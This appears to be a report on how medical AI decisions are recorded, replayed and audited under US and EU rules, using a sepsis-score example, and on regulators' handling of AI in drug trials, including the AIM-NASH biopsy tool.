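| 04:00 | Sepsis software | Created risk score, 28%, and alarm |
| 04:04 | Nurse | Acknowledged alarm |
| 05:30 | Nurse | Recorded first dose of antibiotics |

Every entry is correct, and together they suggest that the software did not use a result that had been available for ten minutes. But the audit trail does not show which values the software used at 03:00, which version was running, or how it calculated 17%. Audit trails are good at exposing people who alter data, which did not happen in this case.

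### What a decision record contains

For the 03:00 score, a full decision record would have eight items.

| Item | Entry for the 03:00 score | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Heart rate 112, no lactate | What the software knew at the time |
| Preprocessing | Missing lactate replaced by 1.4, the hospital's median | How the software altered the data before scoring |
| Model version | Version 8, with a digital fingerprint of its file | Which parameters produced the score |
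| Settings | Alarm threshold 20% | Why the score did or did not cause an alarm |
| Random seed | None, because this model uses no randomness | Whether a variable output is repeatable |
| Output | 17%, no alarm | Whether the replay matches |
| What the user saw | "17%" on the ward list, with no sign that lactate was missing | Whether the display was misleading |
| What the user did | Nurse opened the list at 03:06 and took no action | How the output affected care |

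The software has to save its inputs as they arrive, because staff later correct and complete the patient's chart. A program that starts its random number generator from the same number, called the random seed, makes the same "random" choices again, so the seed matters for a generative model or for replaying a random treatment allocation in a trial.

The last two items concern people. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, argues that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. A hospital would need to name the reviewer, state what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

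If the manufacturer updates the model under a change plan, the record should also give the plan's version number, so that the reviewer can find the tests that version 8 had to pass. A model that retrains every night needs an archived copy of each night's version. The decision record shows only what version 8 did with its inputs. To find out how training produced version 8's parameters, a reviewer would also need the training data, code and settings, each with its own identifier.

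### Replaying the disputed score

A real sepsis model has many inputs, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose version 8 calculates the risk like this:

z = −4.4 + 0.02 × heart rate + 0.4 × lactate

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The reviewer takes version 8 from the archive, checks its fingerprint and enters the stored values. With a heart rate of 112 and the substitute lactate of 1.4, z is −4.4 + 2.24 + 0.56 = −1.60, and the risk is 17%. This matches the recorded score, so the software worked as its developer intended.

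Next the reviewer changes only the lactate, to its true value of 3.1, which gives a z of −0.92 and a risk of 28%. The family is therefore right that the alarm would have sounded at 03:00 if the software had used this result, but the stored input shows that the software had not received it. The hospital checks the interface, the program that passes laboratory results to other software, and finds that it sends results only once an hour, at a quarter past, so the 02:50 result left at 03:15. The hospital can fix this by sending each result immediately.

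The match does not show that version 8 is well designed. By replacing a missing lactate with a typical one, the software treats an untested patient as if his result were normal, and the screen did not show the nurse that this had happened. A reviewer could reasonably count that as a fault in the product. Replay also cannot show whether an alarm at 03:00 would have saved the man's kidneys. The late result delayed the alarm by an hour, but another 90 minutes passed between the alarm and the antibiotics.

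Suppose the hospital kept everything except the input as received. The preprocessing entry still shows that the software replaced a missing lactate with 1.4, but not why. The hospital's interface may not have delivered the result, or the software may have received 3.1 and rejected it, perhaps because it did not recognise the unit. Replay gives 17% either way. Unless the interface keeps its own log, nobody can tell whether the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault, or what to repair.

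If the preprocessing entry is missing too, the reviewer has only the current chart. Rerunning the algorithm on it gives 28%, not the recorded 17%, so the reviewer can't rule out that a different version was running or that somebody changed the score.

### What the law requires

None of the main American and European rules on electronic records clearly requires all eight items for a medical model.

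| Rule | Where it applies | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records that FDA rules require | Who created, changed or deleted a record, and when | In force |
| ICH E6(R3) | Clinical trials | Changes to data and actions in a workflow, manual or automated | Applied in the EU since July 2025; FDA guidance since September 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
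| EU Annex 11 | Drug manufacturing | Changes and deletions, according to risk | 2011 version in force; revision in draft |
| EU Annex 22 | AI in critical manufacturing steps | Test evidence, changes and human review | Draft of July 2025 |

Part 11 is the FDA's regulation on electronic records and signatures. As of 5 June 2026, eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires companies to use secure, time-stamped audit trails to record "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. A score that software calculates every hour does not seem to be an operator entry. The section also requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy and consistent performance, which gives an inspector grounds to ask for evidence such as a replay. However, it does not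 mention a model's inputs or version.

Part 11 also covers only records that other FDA rules require or that companies submit to the agency. It applies to the manufacturer's test results for version 8, but generally not to a bedside score unless the score is also trial data. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement but would still enforce the underlying rules on records.

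ICH E6(R3) is the current international guideline on good clinical practice in human trials. Its definition of an audit trail explicitly includes automated actions, so it suits software better than Part 11 does. Trial systems should keep the first entry and each later change, with a reason where appropriate, and staff should not switch the trail off. Under the guideline, more important data need more care. It covers the history of the data more than the calculation that produced them.

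A Healthcare Law Insights article (2026) still relies on the older E6(R2) when it warns that companies may be unable to reproduce trial documents drafted with a language model, though the problem is the same under either edition. More specific European advice may follow. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of a data group, gave late 2026 as the expected date for a mature draft of an annex on computerised systems in trials.

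### Logs under the AI Act

*Article 12* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the manufacturer monitor the system after sale, and helping the hospital that deploys it monitor its operation. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. Article 12 has no equivalent list for medical systems such as a sepsis model.

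appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* also notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. A manufacturer might log only errors, restarts and changes of version. A notified body could object that nobody can monitor a model's performance from such a log, but the manufacturer would have no list of required items to check against.

Article 19 requires manufacturers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for hospitals. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page confirms for deployers. If the sepsis software runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may have no logs to keep.

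Six months is short for medicine, because the man's family might take longer than that to request his records and find a lawyer. One could argue that an "appropriate" period for a sepsis model is several years, but a hospital that deletes its logs after seven months can say it met the stated minimum. EU device law requires manufacturers to keep a device's technical documentation for at least ten years after they sell the last unit. The manufacturer could therefore still have the description of version 8 most of a decade after the hospital deleted the inputs needed to replay it.

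The logging duties could still change before August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the Commission's power to remove duplicate duties. That power seems unlikely to affect the logging duties, because the device regulations have no comparable article on automatic logs. The proposed revision of the device regulations is a bigger uncertainty. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the simplification of the regulations in December.

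### The EU manufacturing rules

In a drug factory, the disputed output might be a model's decision to accept a batch. Under Annex 11, the EU's 2011 guidance on computerised systems in manufacturing, companies should consider, according to risk, keeping an audit trail of changes and deletions relevant to quality, and should document the reasons for them. Bioprocess Online (2025) reports that a draft revision would expand the annex from five pages to 19. Paris (2026) wrote in *European GMP Regulations* in April that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. The 2011 version still applies.

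A separate draft annex on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is much stricter about adaptive models. Published by an association of medicines inspectorates, it covers only static models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Models that learn during use, and models whose output can vary, "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications". This would make replay far easier, since a factory would have few versions to archive and every replay should match the original output.

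The draft's detailed record-keeping requirements apply mainly to testing. While testing a model, the company would log the features that contributed to each decision and, where applicable, the model's confidence. It would also keep the test data and record how many times it had used them. Once the model is in use, the company would control changes, watch for drift and, if it relied on human review in place of full testing, keep records of that review. The draft does not expressly require the company to store the inputs and output of each decision in production. Other manufacturing rules require batch records, which may fill part of this gap.

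Draft Annex 22's exclusion of adaptive models may not last. For a workshop in summer 2026, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and whether any critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of safeguards. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and confirmed on 4 November that it was not yet final. The minutes of the June meeting put publication in early 2027.

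### A standard for AI logging

ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for logging in AI systems in general. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, while a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European version as a final draft.

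The companion standard matters more for the AI Act, because its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft requires manufacturers to use risk management to identify which events to log. A maker of sepsis software would still have to decide for itself that a missing lactate value should be logged.

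### Proving that nobody altered the record

A decision record is weak evidence if the hospital or manufacturer could have edited it after the patient came to harm. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new record and on the fingerprint before it:

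hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new risk score and keeps the last two digits. Starting from zero, scores of 17, 28 and 31 give the fingerprints 17, 47 and 60. If somebody later changes the first score to 22, the fingerprints become 22, 82 and 05. The last one no longer matches the stored 60, which reveals the change even though nobody touched the third record. A real hash function such as SHA-256 gives a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same fingerprint.

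Someone who controls the entire chain can change a record and recalculate every later fingerprint. The hospital should therefore send the latest fingerprint each day to an outside party, such as a time-stamping service. If someone then rewrote Monday's records on Friday, the new chain would not match the fingerprint sent on Monday night. The outside party learns nothing about the patients, because it holds only a short string of characters.

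A hash chain cannot detect a record that was false from the start. If the software wrote the wrong version number, the chain will preserve the error. Part 11 requires companies to be able to detect altered records, but it does not require a hash chain or any other specific method.

### When replay is impossible or inexact

Replaying a decision requires the model version that made it, which the manufacturer may no longer have if an outside supplier has changed or retired a licensed language model. Without that version, a reviewer can still judge whether the recorded answer was good advice but can't test what would have happened with a different input. Healthcare Law Insights recommends contracts that identify which version generated each output and give the customer a right to audit. The EMA's workshop questions also covered how manufacturers can track changes and preserve independent audits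 when they buy AI through the cloud.

Some models give different outputs for the same input. A reviewer with the stored seed can often repeat the random choices, but small differences may remain because computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Chips that do thousands of additions at once may do them in a different order each time. This rarely matters for a sepsis score unless the score is almost exactly 20%. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, which then affects every later word.

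Without the seed, a reviewer can run a generative device many times and count how often it repeats the harmful answer. If the answer comes up once in 1,000 runs on average, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Failing to reproduce the answer is therefore weak evidence that the device never gave it, so the record has to include the original output.

Storing the records is cheap for a model like the one in the example. A hospital that scored 500 inpatients every hour would produce 12,000 scores a day. At two kilobytes each, they would take up about 9 gigabytes a year. Scans are much larger, but the record can point to the copy the hospital already keeps and include its fingerprint. Archiving model versions costs more if the model is large and changes nightly. The manufacturer also has to preserve the software that runs the model, since a file of parameters may be useless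 in ten years if no computer can load it.

Privacy law, however, limits how long hospitals can keep decision records, which duplicate health data and show how quickly each nurse responded. The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Patients can ask for deletion sooner, but they can't insist on it where the law requires the hospital to keep the data or the hospital needs it for a legal claim. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, treats the AI Act's six-month period as a baseline for retention schedules. A hospital that wants to keep records longer should write down why.

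A hospital can delete one record without breaking a hash chain if it stores the patient's data separately and puts only the fingerprint in the chain. Somebody might reverse the fingerprint by trying every plausible combination of heart rate and lactate, so the software should add a secret random number to each record before hashing and delete that number along with the data. Reviewers can still verify the rest of the chain, but nobody can replay the deleted decision.

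### From one decision to an audit

A hospital that has traced one late alarm to its interface will want to know how many other patients the fault affected. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health, sets out a method for investigating such faults. The auditors first map the system, including the clinical task and every component that could contribute to an error. For the sepsis model, the map would run from the blood sample through the laboratory, the interface and the software to the nurse's screen, so the auditors could find an interface fault that they would miss if they examined only the model.

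The auditors then carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, listing how each component could fail and what would happen to patients. Usually, a team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. A late lactate result might score 7 × 6 × 9 = 378, and a result in the wrong unit 9 × 2 × 4 = 72. The scores are judgements, so the products are only a rough guide to what the team should test first. Decision records make the frequency score more accurate, because the team can count how often the lactate result had not arrived in time instead of guessing.

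Liu and colleagues suggest three kinds of test. In exploratory error analysis, auditors read through the model's mistakes and look for common features. Subgroup tests can compare patients grouped by medical or technical features, as well as by sex or race. Adversarial testing means giving the model difficult or altered inputs to see when it fails.

Suppose the hospital finds 400 sepsis cases in its decision records. The model flagged 70% of the 300 patients whose lactate results had arrived, but only 30% of the 100 whose results had not. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Late results may explain only part of this gap, because doctors order lactate tests earlier for patients who look sicker. The auditors can check by replaying the 100 cases with the lactate values that came in later. If the model flags 55 of them instead of 30, then 25 more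 patients would have had an earlier alarm if their results had arrived on time.

Liu and colleagues propose that developers and users share responsibility for audits. In the sepsis example, an audit needs both parties because the hospital knows when its interface sends results and the manufacturer knows what its software does when a result is missing.

### Audits with and without access to the model

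How much an auditor can find out depends on the access the manufacturer allows.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Stored inputs, outputs and outcomes | Measure errors, compare groups, find missing data | Testing what the model would do with a different input |
| The same, plus running the model | Replay decisions, change one input at a time, try rare cases | Seeing why the model responds as it does |
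| Parameters, code and training data as well | Examine components separately, look for errors in training, suggest repairs | How staff respond to the output |

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur argue for audits in which the auditor can run a model but not look inside it. The company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, and the same test works after an update or a complete change of method. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet occurred, and the audits are cheap enough to repeat often. Cen and Alur accept that these audits can't show whether the developer followed good practice, and that other evidence is often necessary.

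They also write that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the AI would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor gets the version used on patients, with the same preprocessing and settings. A manufacturer could supply version 9 for an audit of decisions made by version 8, by mistake or deliberately. A fingerprint of the model file in every decision record would let the auditor detect the substitution.

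Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this kind of access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. According to Cen and Alur's summary, an auditor who can only run a model struggles to understand its behaviour as a whole, can't study its components separately and can't suggest how to fix a fault. A simple test may also mislead. In the sepsis case, an auditor who always supplied a lactate value would never discover what the model does when that value is missing.

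For most disputes about a single patient, stored records and the ability to run the right version of the model should be enough. Access to the training data becomes more important when auditors know that a model fails in one group and want to repair it. For example, the sepsis model was trained on outcomes that its own warnings had changed, and nobody could diagnose that fault from the parameters alone.

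### Who may demand the records

In the United States, FDA inspectors can examine and copy the records that device manufacturers must keep. They also check how drug companies use AI. The software company Scilife reports that an FDA warning letter to a manufacturer in April 2026 had a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI. Patients have a federal right to see the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them. That right probably covers a stored risk score, but not the manufacturer's model. A court can order a company to hand over more, as one did in the UnitedHealth case.

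The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will let authorities obtain a manufacturer's logs on reasoned request. They will be able to demand source code only if it is necessary for assessing compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. Under the GDPR, patients can request a copy of their personal data, which should include the inputs and the score. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical devices.

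The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, may give companies a stronger reason to keep good records. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Claimants generally have three years from the time they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A manufacturer that deleted its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could be unable to show that its software worked properly.

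### What audits have found

Published audits have uncovered serious faults in models that seemed accurate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) audited a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and scored 0.980 at another hospital. The audit found two problems that the AUROC alone would not have revealed. At the other hospital, the original threshold no longer gave the expected balance between missed fractures and false alarms, and the model made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease.

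Pharmaceutical Online describes a case from drug manufacturing, as told by a consultant to the company. An AI tool read reports of production problems and proposed a risk rating for each one, which the quality team approved. Every rating looked reasonable, but when the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site never received a high one. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and rated problems low or medium when it didn't find them. The account gives no numbers, but it shows how people who check one output at a time can miss a fault.

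The Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model and the study by Obermeyer and colleagues of the cost-predicting program also found faults in the software without seeing inside it. All four investigations compared outputs across many patients or reports, and none depended on an exact replay of one decision. This suggests that a hospital with a small budget should first store the inputs, software version, output and outcome for every patient, then add the means to replay decisions.

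Published examples can't show how often audits succeed, because audits that find nothing are less likely to appear in journals. Researchers could test audits more fairly by planting known faults in copies of a model, giving some auditors full decision records and others only an audit trail, and counting how many faults each group finds.

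## Models that select trial participants or measure outcomes

A model's mistake in a drug trial can harm patients who never encounter the model, because the trial's result determines whether doctors prescribe the drug. Some mistakes make a useless drug look effective, while others only make the trial slower and more expensive. Regulators ask for much less evidence about models that can only cause delay and expense.

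### Where a model can affect the result

A company might use a model to find eligible patients, predict how participants would have done without the drug, or score scans and biopsies.

| Use | Error that can mislead | Error that mainly slows the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patients | Leaving out a group that responds differently to the drug | Missing eligible patients at random, or flagging people whom staff then reject |
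| Predicting a comparison group | Wrong predictions that replace real untreated patients | Weak predictions used only to adjust a randomised comparison |
| Scoring scans or biopsies | Errors that differ between the drug and placebo groups | Random errors that are equally common in both groups |

Recruitment errors usually do the least harm to the comparison between trial groups. Selection happens before randomisation, so a model that picks unusual patients picks them for both groups. The comparison is still fair for the people in the trial, but the result may not apply to those the model did not select.

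Predicted outcomes are much riskier when they replace a placebo group than when they adjust the results of a randomised trial. Suppose a company gives everyone the drug and compares their death rate with a model's prediction for untreated patients. If 30% would have died without the drug but the model, trained on older records, predicts 36%, a useless drug appears to save six lives per 100 patients. In a randomised trial with a real placebo group, the statistician can instead use each participant's predicted outcome as a baseline measurement, like age. If the predictions have a correlation r with the real outcomes, adjusting for them reduces the variance of a continuous result by a fraction of about r². A correlation of 0.5 would let the company recruit 300 people instead of 400. A correlation of zero would not allow a smaller trial, but it would not create a false effect either. In 2022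 the EMA accepted PROCOVA, a method that adjusts for predictions in this way.

Scoring errors can make a drug look less effective or more effective than it is. Suppose a drug improves scarring of the liver in 40% of patients and placebo in 20%, and a reader recognises 80% of real improvements but also reports improvement in 10% of patients who had none. The reader will record improvement in 38% of the drug group and 24% of the placebo group. The measured benefit shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the company needs a little over twice as many patients to detect it. Now suppose the drug does nothing for scarring but clears fat from the liver, and the reader mistakes less fat for less scarring. If real improvement is 20% in both groups and false reports rise to 20% in the drug group alone, the trial will record improvement in 32% of patients on the drug and 24% on placebo. Recruiting more patients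 would make this false benefit look more certain.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as tools that save a company effort without affecting patient safety or the reliability of a study. It therefore probably covers a program that decides who enters a trial, but may not cover one that suggests names for staff to look up.

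The draft's central idea is credibility, meaning justified trust in a model for one particular job. The amount of evidence needed depends on model risk, which combines ratings of model influence (how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be).

The FDA illustrates its model risk ratings with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so model risk is high. In the other, a model uses images to check whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But the factory also measures a sample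 from every batch, which lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the risk as medium.

The same steps apply to recruitment, although neither case concerns it. Suppose a company wants to test a drug that may prevent sepsis but can cause serious bleeding. It plans to use the sepsis model from earlier sections to enrol hospital patients with a predicted risk of at least 30%.

| Step | What the company does | Entry for the recruitment model |
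|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the question | Which inpatients are likely enough to develop sepsis to justify the risk of bleeding? |
| 2 | Define the context of use | The model scores every inpatient hourly, and a score of 30% or more is the only risk criterion for entry |
| 3 | Assess model risk | High influence and high consequence, so high risk |
| 4 | Plan the evidence | Test on patients from a health system that supplied no training data |
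| 5 | Carry out the plan | Run the test |
| 6 | Report results and deviations | 80 of 400 patients above the threshold developed sepsis |
| 7 | Decide whether the model is adequate | Not for this use as planned |

The company had assumed that 35% of the placebo group would develop sepsis and that the drug would prevent three cases in ten. Under those assumptions, it needed about 590 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The test found a rate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. At that rate, the trial needs about 1,220 participants. The comparison would still be fair, but hundreds more people would risk bleeding, many of them with little to gain.

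Under step 7 of the draft, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the planned use. Here the company might also require a raised lactate level and a doctor's confirmation. This would lower the model's influence but not the decision consequence, which the FDA rates regardless of how anyone uses the model.

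A doctor's sign-off can reduce a model's rated influence more than its actual influence. If the doctor sees a score of 34% and approves almost everyone, the model's score still largely determines who is selected. The draft partly addresses this by recommending that companies test the human and the model together wherever a person is involved. But in this trial the doctor sees only patients the model has flagged. Nobody reviews those below the threshold, so the model's score alone excludes them. It would make sense to rate the model's influence on inclusion and exclusion separately.

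Step 4 requires most of the work. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for the inputs, architecture, parameters, training method, data sources, and performance figures with confidence intervals. For some low-risk models, it may ask for very little. The draft sets no pass marks and recommends that companies agree on the risk rating and the plan with the agency early. This case-by-case approach is sensible because models can do many different jobs, but it means two companies with similar models may face different demands, and outsiders may never learn why.

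The draft covers models that change in less detail. It notes that the FDA typically assesses locked data and outputs from a model at one point in time, and it discusses later maintenance mainly for models used in drug factories. For these models, a manufacturer can propose in its marketing application which future changes it could make without prior submission, much as a device maker does in a predetermined change control plan.

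### Whether the guidance is final

The FDA has not finalised the draft. Its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the document as a draft in June 2026, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as pending. No report of a final version had appeared by early December. A search for one may need both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", because federal agencies now use the second term in place of the first, according to the FDA's main page on the subject (FDA, 2026).

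In July, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the FDA's drug centre had added a supplement on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its list of planned guidance for the year. The centre does not have to follow the list. The agency has also proposed a pilot on AI in early-phase trials. Companies and academics have asked it for clearer objectives and measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

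Two of the people behind the policy, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh, have also left, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Tala Fakhouri, the 2025 draft's contact at the drug centre, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

### The European position on fixing a model

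EMA finalized its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in September 2024, but the paper does not bind companies. It classifies uses much as the FDA does, by whether a model creates a high risk for patients or has a high impact on a regulator's decision. It is stricter than the FDA about changing a model during a pivotal trial, the late-stage trial meant to prove a drug works.

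The company should lock every model and data-processing step, and describe them in the statistical analysis plan, before anyone opens the trial data that will test the hypothesis. The paper does not accept incremental learning in such a trial. A company that wants to modify a model during the trial must consult the regulator and amend the plan. If it makes an unplanned change after unblinding, the regulator treats the analysis as post hoc, and the company can't use it as confirmatory evidence.

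Without the rule, a company that knew which biopsies came from treated patients could try several versions of a scoring model and keep the one most favourable to its drug. This could happen without bad faith, since engineers naturally look harder for faults in a model that has just given a disappointing result. However, locking the model may leave a known error in place until the trial ends. To reduce this problem, the company can plan a second analysis with a corrected version and present it as supporting evidence.

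The EMA is less strict about monitoring the safety of medicines already on sale, where it allows a model to keep learning as it classifies reports of side effects. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *EMA's finalised reflection paper on the use of AI* that the final text still endorses black-box models in certain instances. The EMA prefers readable models and, roughly as Rudin wanted, expects a developer who uses a black box to show that readable ones performed unsatisfactorily.

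### The joint principles of January 2026

The FDA and EMA published ten shared principles in January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) applies them to evidence from laboratory studies, trials, manufacturing and monitoring after sale. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists the first four as human-centric design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use. The others cover expertise, data governance, model design, performance assessment, life-cycle management and clear information.

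The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* presents its principles as something for developers to consider, and they add no requirements that a company must meet. They are useful mainly because the FDA and the EMA now both use the terms "context of use" and "risk-based", so a company can prepare one description of a model for both agencies. They do not settle whether the FDA would follow the EMA in refusing to allow incremental learning in a pivotal trial.

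### AIM-NASH, a tool for reading liver biopsies

Both agencies have now approved AIM-NASH, an AI tool made by the Boston company PathAI, for use in drug trials. It scores biopsies from patients with MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The tool's name uses the disease's former name, NASH.

A pathologist grades four features of each biopsy: fat from 0 to 3, inflammation within the liver lobules from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Trials can use these grades to decide who enters and whether the drug worked. A one-point difference can change either decision, and pathologists often disagree by a point. EMA's *DRAFT Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2024) describes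 agreement on inflammation and ballooning as only poor to moderate, even among experts, and says training has not solved the problem.

AIM-NASH uses two sets of neural networks in sequence. The first, trained on roughly 500,000 small image patches, marks each feature on the scanned slide. The second, trained on scores from ten expert liver pathologists, converts the pattern of marks into grades. According to the EMA, the training data included more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists on over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. PathAI tested the models on one set of slides and then on a second, held-out set. Once the models met criteria fixed in advance, PathAI locked them and then began the formal validation.

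The validation compared AIM-NASH with ordinary pathologists. The reference was a panel of two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements, which is the usual method in trials. PathAI measured how closely individual pathologists agreed with the panel, and how closely AIM-NASH did, using weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average disagreement observed) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

κ is 1 when a reader and the panel agree perfectly. If they differ by 0.3 of a grade on average, and pairing the same grades at random would give an average difference of 1.0, κ is 0.7.

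| Feature | AIM-NASH compared with individual pathologists |
|---|---|
| Fat | Non-inferior |
| Scarring | Non-inferior |
| Inflammation | Superior |
| Ballooning | Superior |

The tool did best on the two features that people find hardest to grade consistently. PathAI also presented reanalyses of completed trials, and the EMA concluded from them that the tool made results clearer without introducing bias.

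"Superior" here means that the tool's scores are closer to those of a panel of pathologists, not that it better predicts who will develop liver failure. If the panel tends to over-grade some kind of slide, a model trained on pathologists' scores may well learn the same habit, and the shared error would count as agreement. Consistency doesn't rule out such errors, because a reader can make the same mistake every time. The reanalysed trials are more reassuring than the agreement figures because they could show whether the tool behaves differently on treated livers. A future trial could check this directly by having a blinded panel read a sample of slides and comparing the tool's errors in the drug and placebo groups.

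### What the pathologist does

Neither agency lets AIM-NASH score a biopsy alone. In the EMA's agreed context of use, one central pathologist confirms that the slide is good enough to read, looks for anything else of note, and accepts or rejects each of the four grades. Phase 2 and phase 3 trials can use those grades for enrolment and for their main or secondary outcomes. The slide images must come from an Aperio AT2 scanner.

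The tool is more efficient because it needs only one pathologist, where a panel needs two or three. That pathologist is then the only safeguard, and may be inclined to accept the tool's grade after seeing it first. A sponsor could measure this tendency by recording how often the pathologist rejects a grade, or by including a few slides with deliberately wrong grades and counting how many the pathologist accepts. Without those slides, a rejection rate near zero would be hard to interpret, because it could occur if the tool were excellent or if the pathologist were inattentive.

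The FDA (2025) announced its own qualification of AIM-NASH on 8 December, its first for an AI drug development tool. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* says the qualification covers enrolment and biopsy outcomes for accelerated approval, the FDA's faster route for serious diseases. The FDA's claims were slightly more modest than the EMA's. Xtalks' *FDA qualifies first AI drug development tool* reports that assisted readings matched expert consensus well and performed similarly to individual pathologists' readings, whereas the EMA had found less variability than with the three-pathologist consensus. Qualification does not change the outcomes of trials already under way.

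### The condition that the model stay locked

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (24 April 2025), issued after a public consultation, applies only to the locked tool. Under the draft terms, a major change, such as adding a substantial amount of new training data, may require PathAI to seek qualification again. EMA has no procedure for varying a qualification, so each drug company that relies on the tool must document even minor changes in its own marketing application.

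The EMA encourages PathAI to improve the model, but under the agency's procedure a better version would put an existing qualification in doubt and give every customer extra paperwork. Device makers can avoid this problem with a change control plan, and PathAI itself has one for AISight Dx, its slide-management system. A similar plan for trial tools could specify in advance which slides a new version must read and how closely it must agree with the panel. Trials already under way would keep the old version, since grading the first biopsy with one version and the last with another could make the liver appear to have changed when it had not.

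Many months can pass between a participant's first and last biopsies, and AIM-NASH runs in the cloud, so the drug company depends on PathAI to keep the locked version working until the trial ends and for any later inspection. If a laboratory replaced its scanner mid-trial, its use of the tool would also fall outside the agreed context of use. FDA qualifications likewise apply to a stated context of use, so a substantially different model would presumably have to go back to the FDA too.

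### Whether algorithms skew recruitment

A model that misses more patients in one group will leave that group underrepresented in the trial. The sepsis update described earlier detected 84% of cases among White patients and 60% among Black patients. If a trial used it to find candidates in a population that was 10% Black, and every candidate agreed to take part, 7.4% of participants would be Black. In a trial of 590 people, that means 43 Black participants instead of 59, which makes it harder to learn whether the drug works equally well for them or harms them more often.

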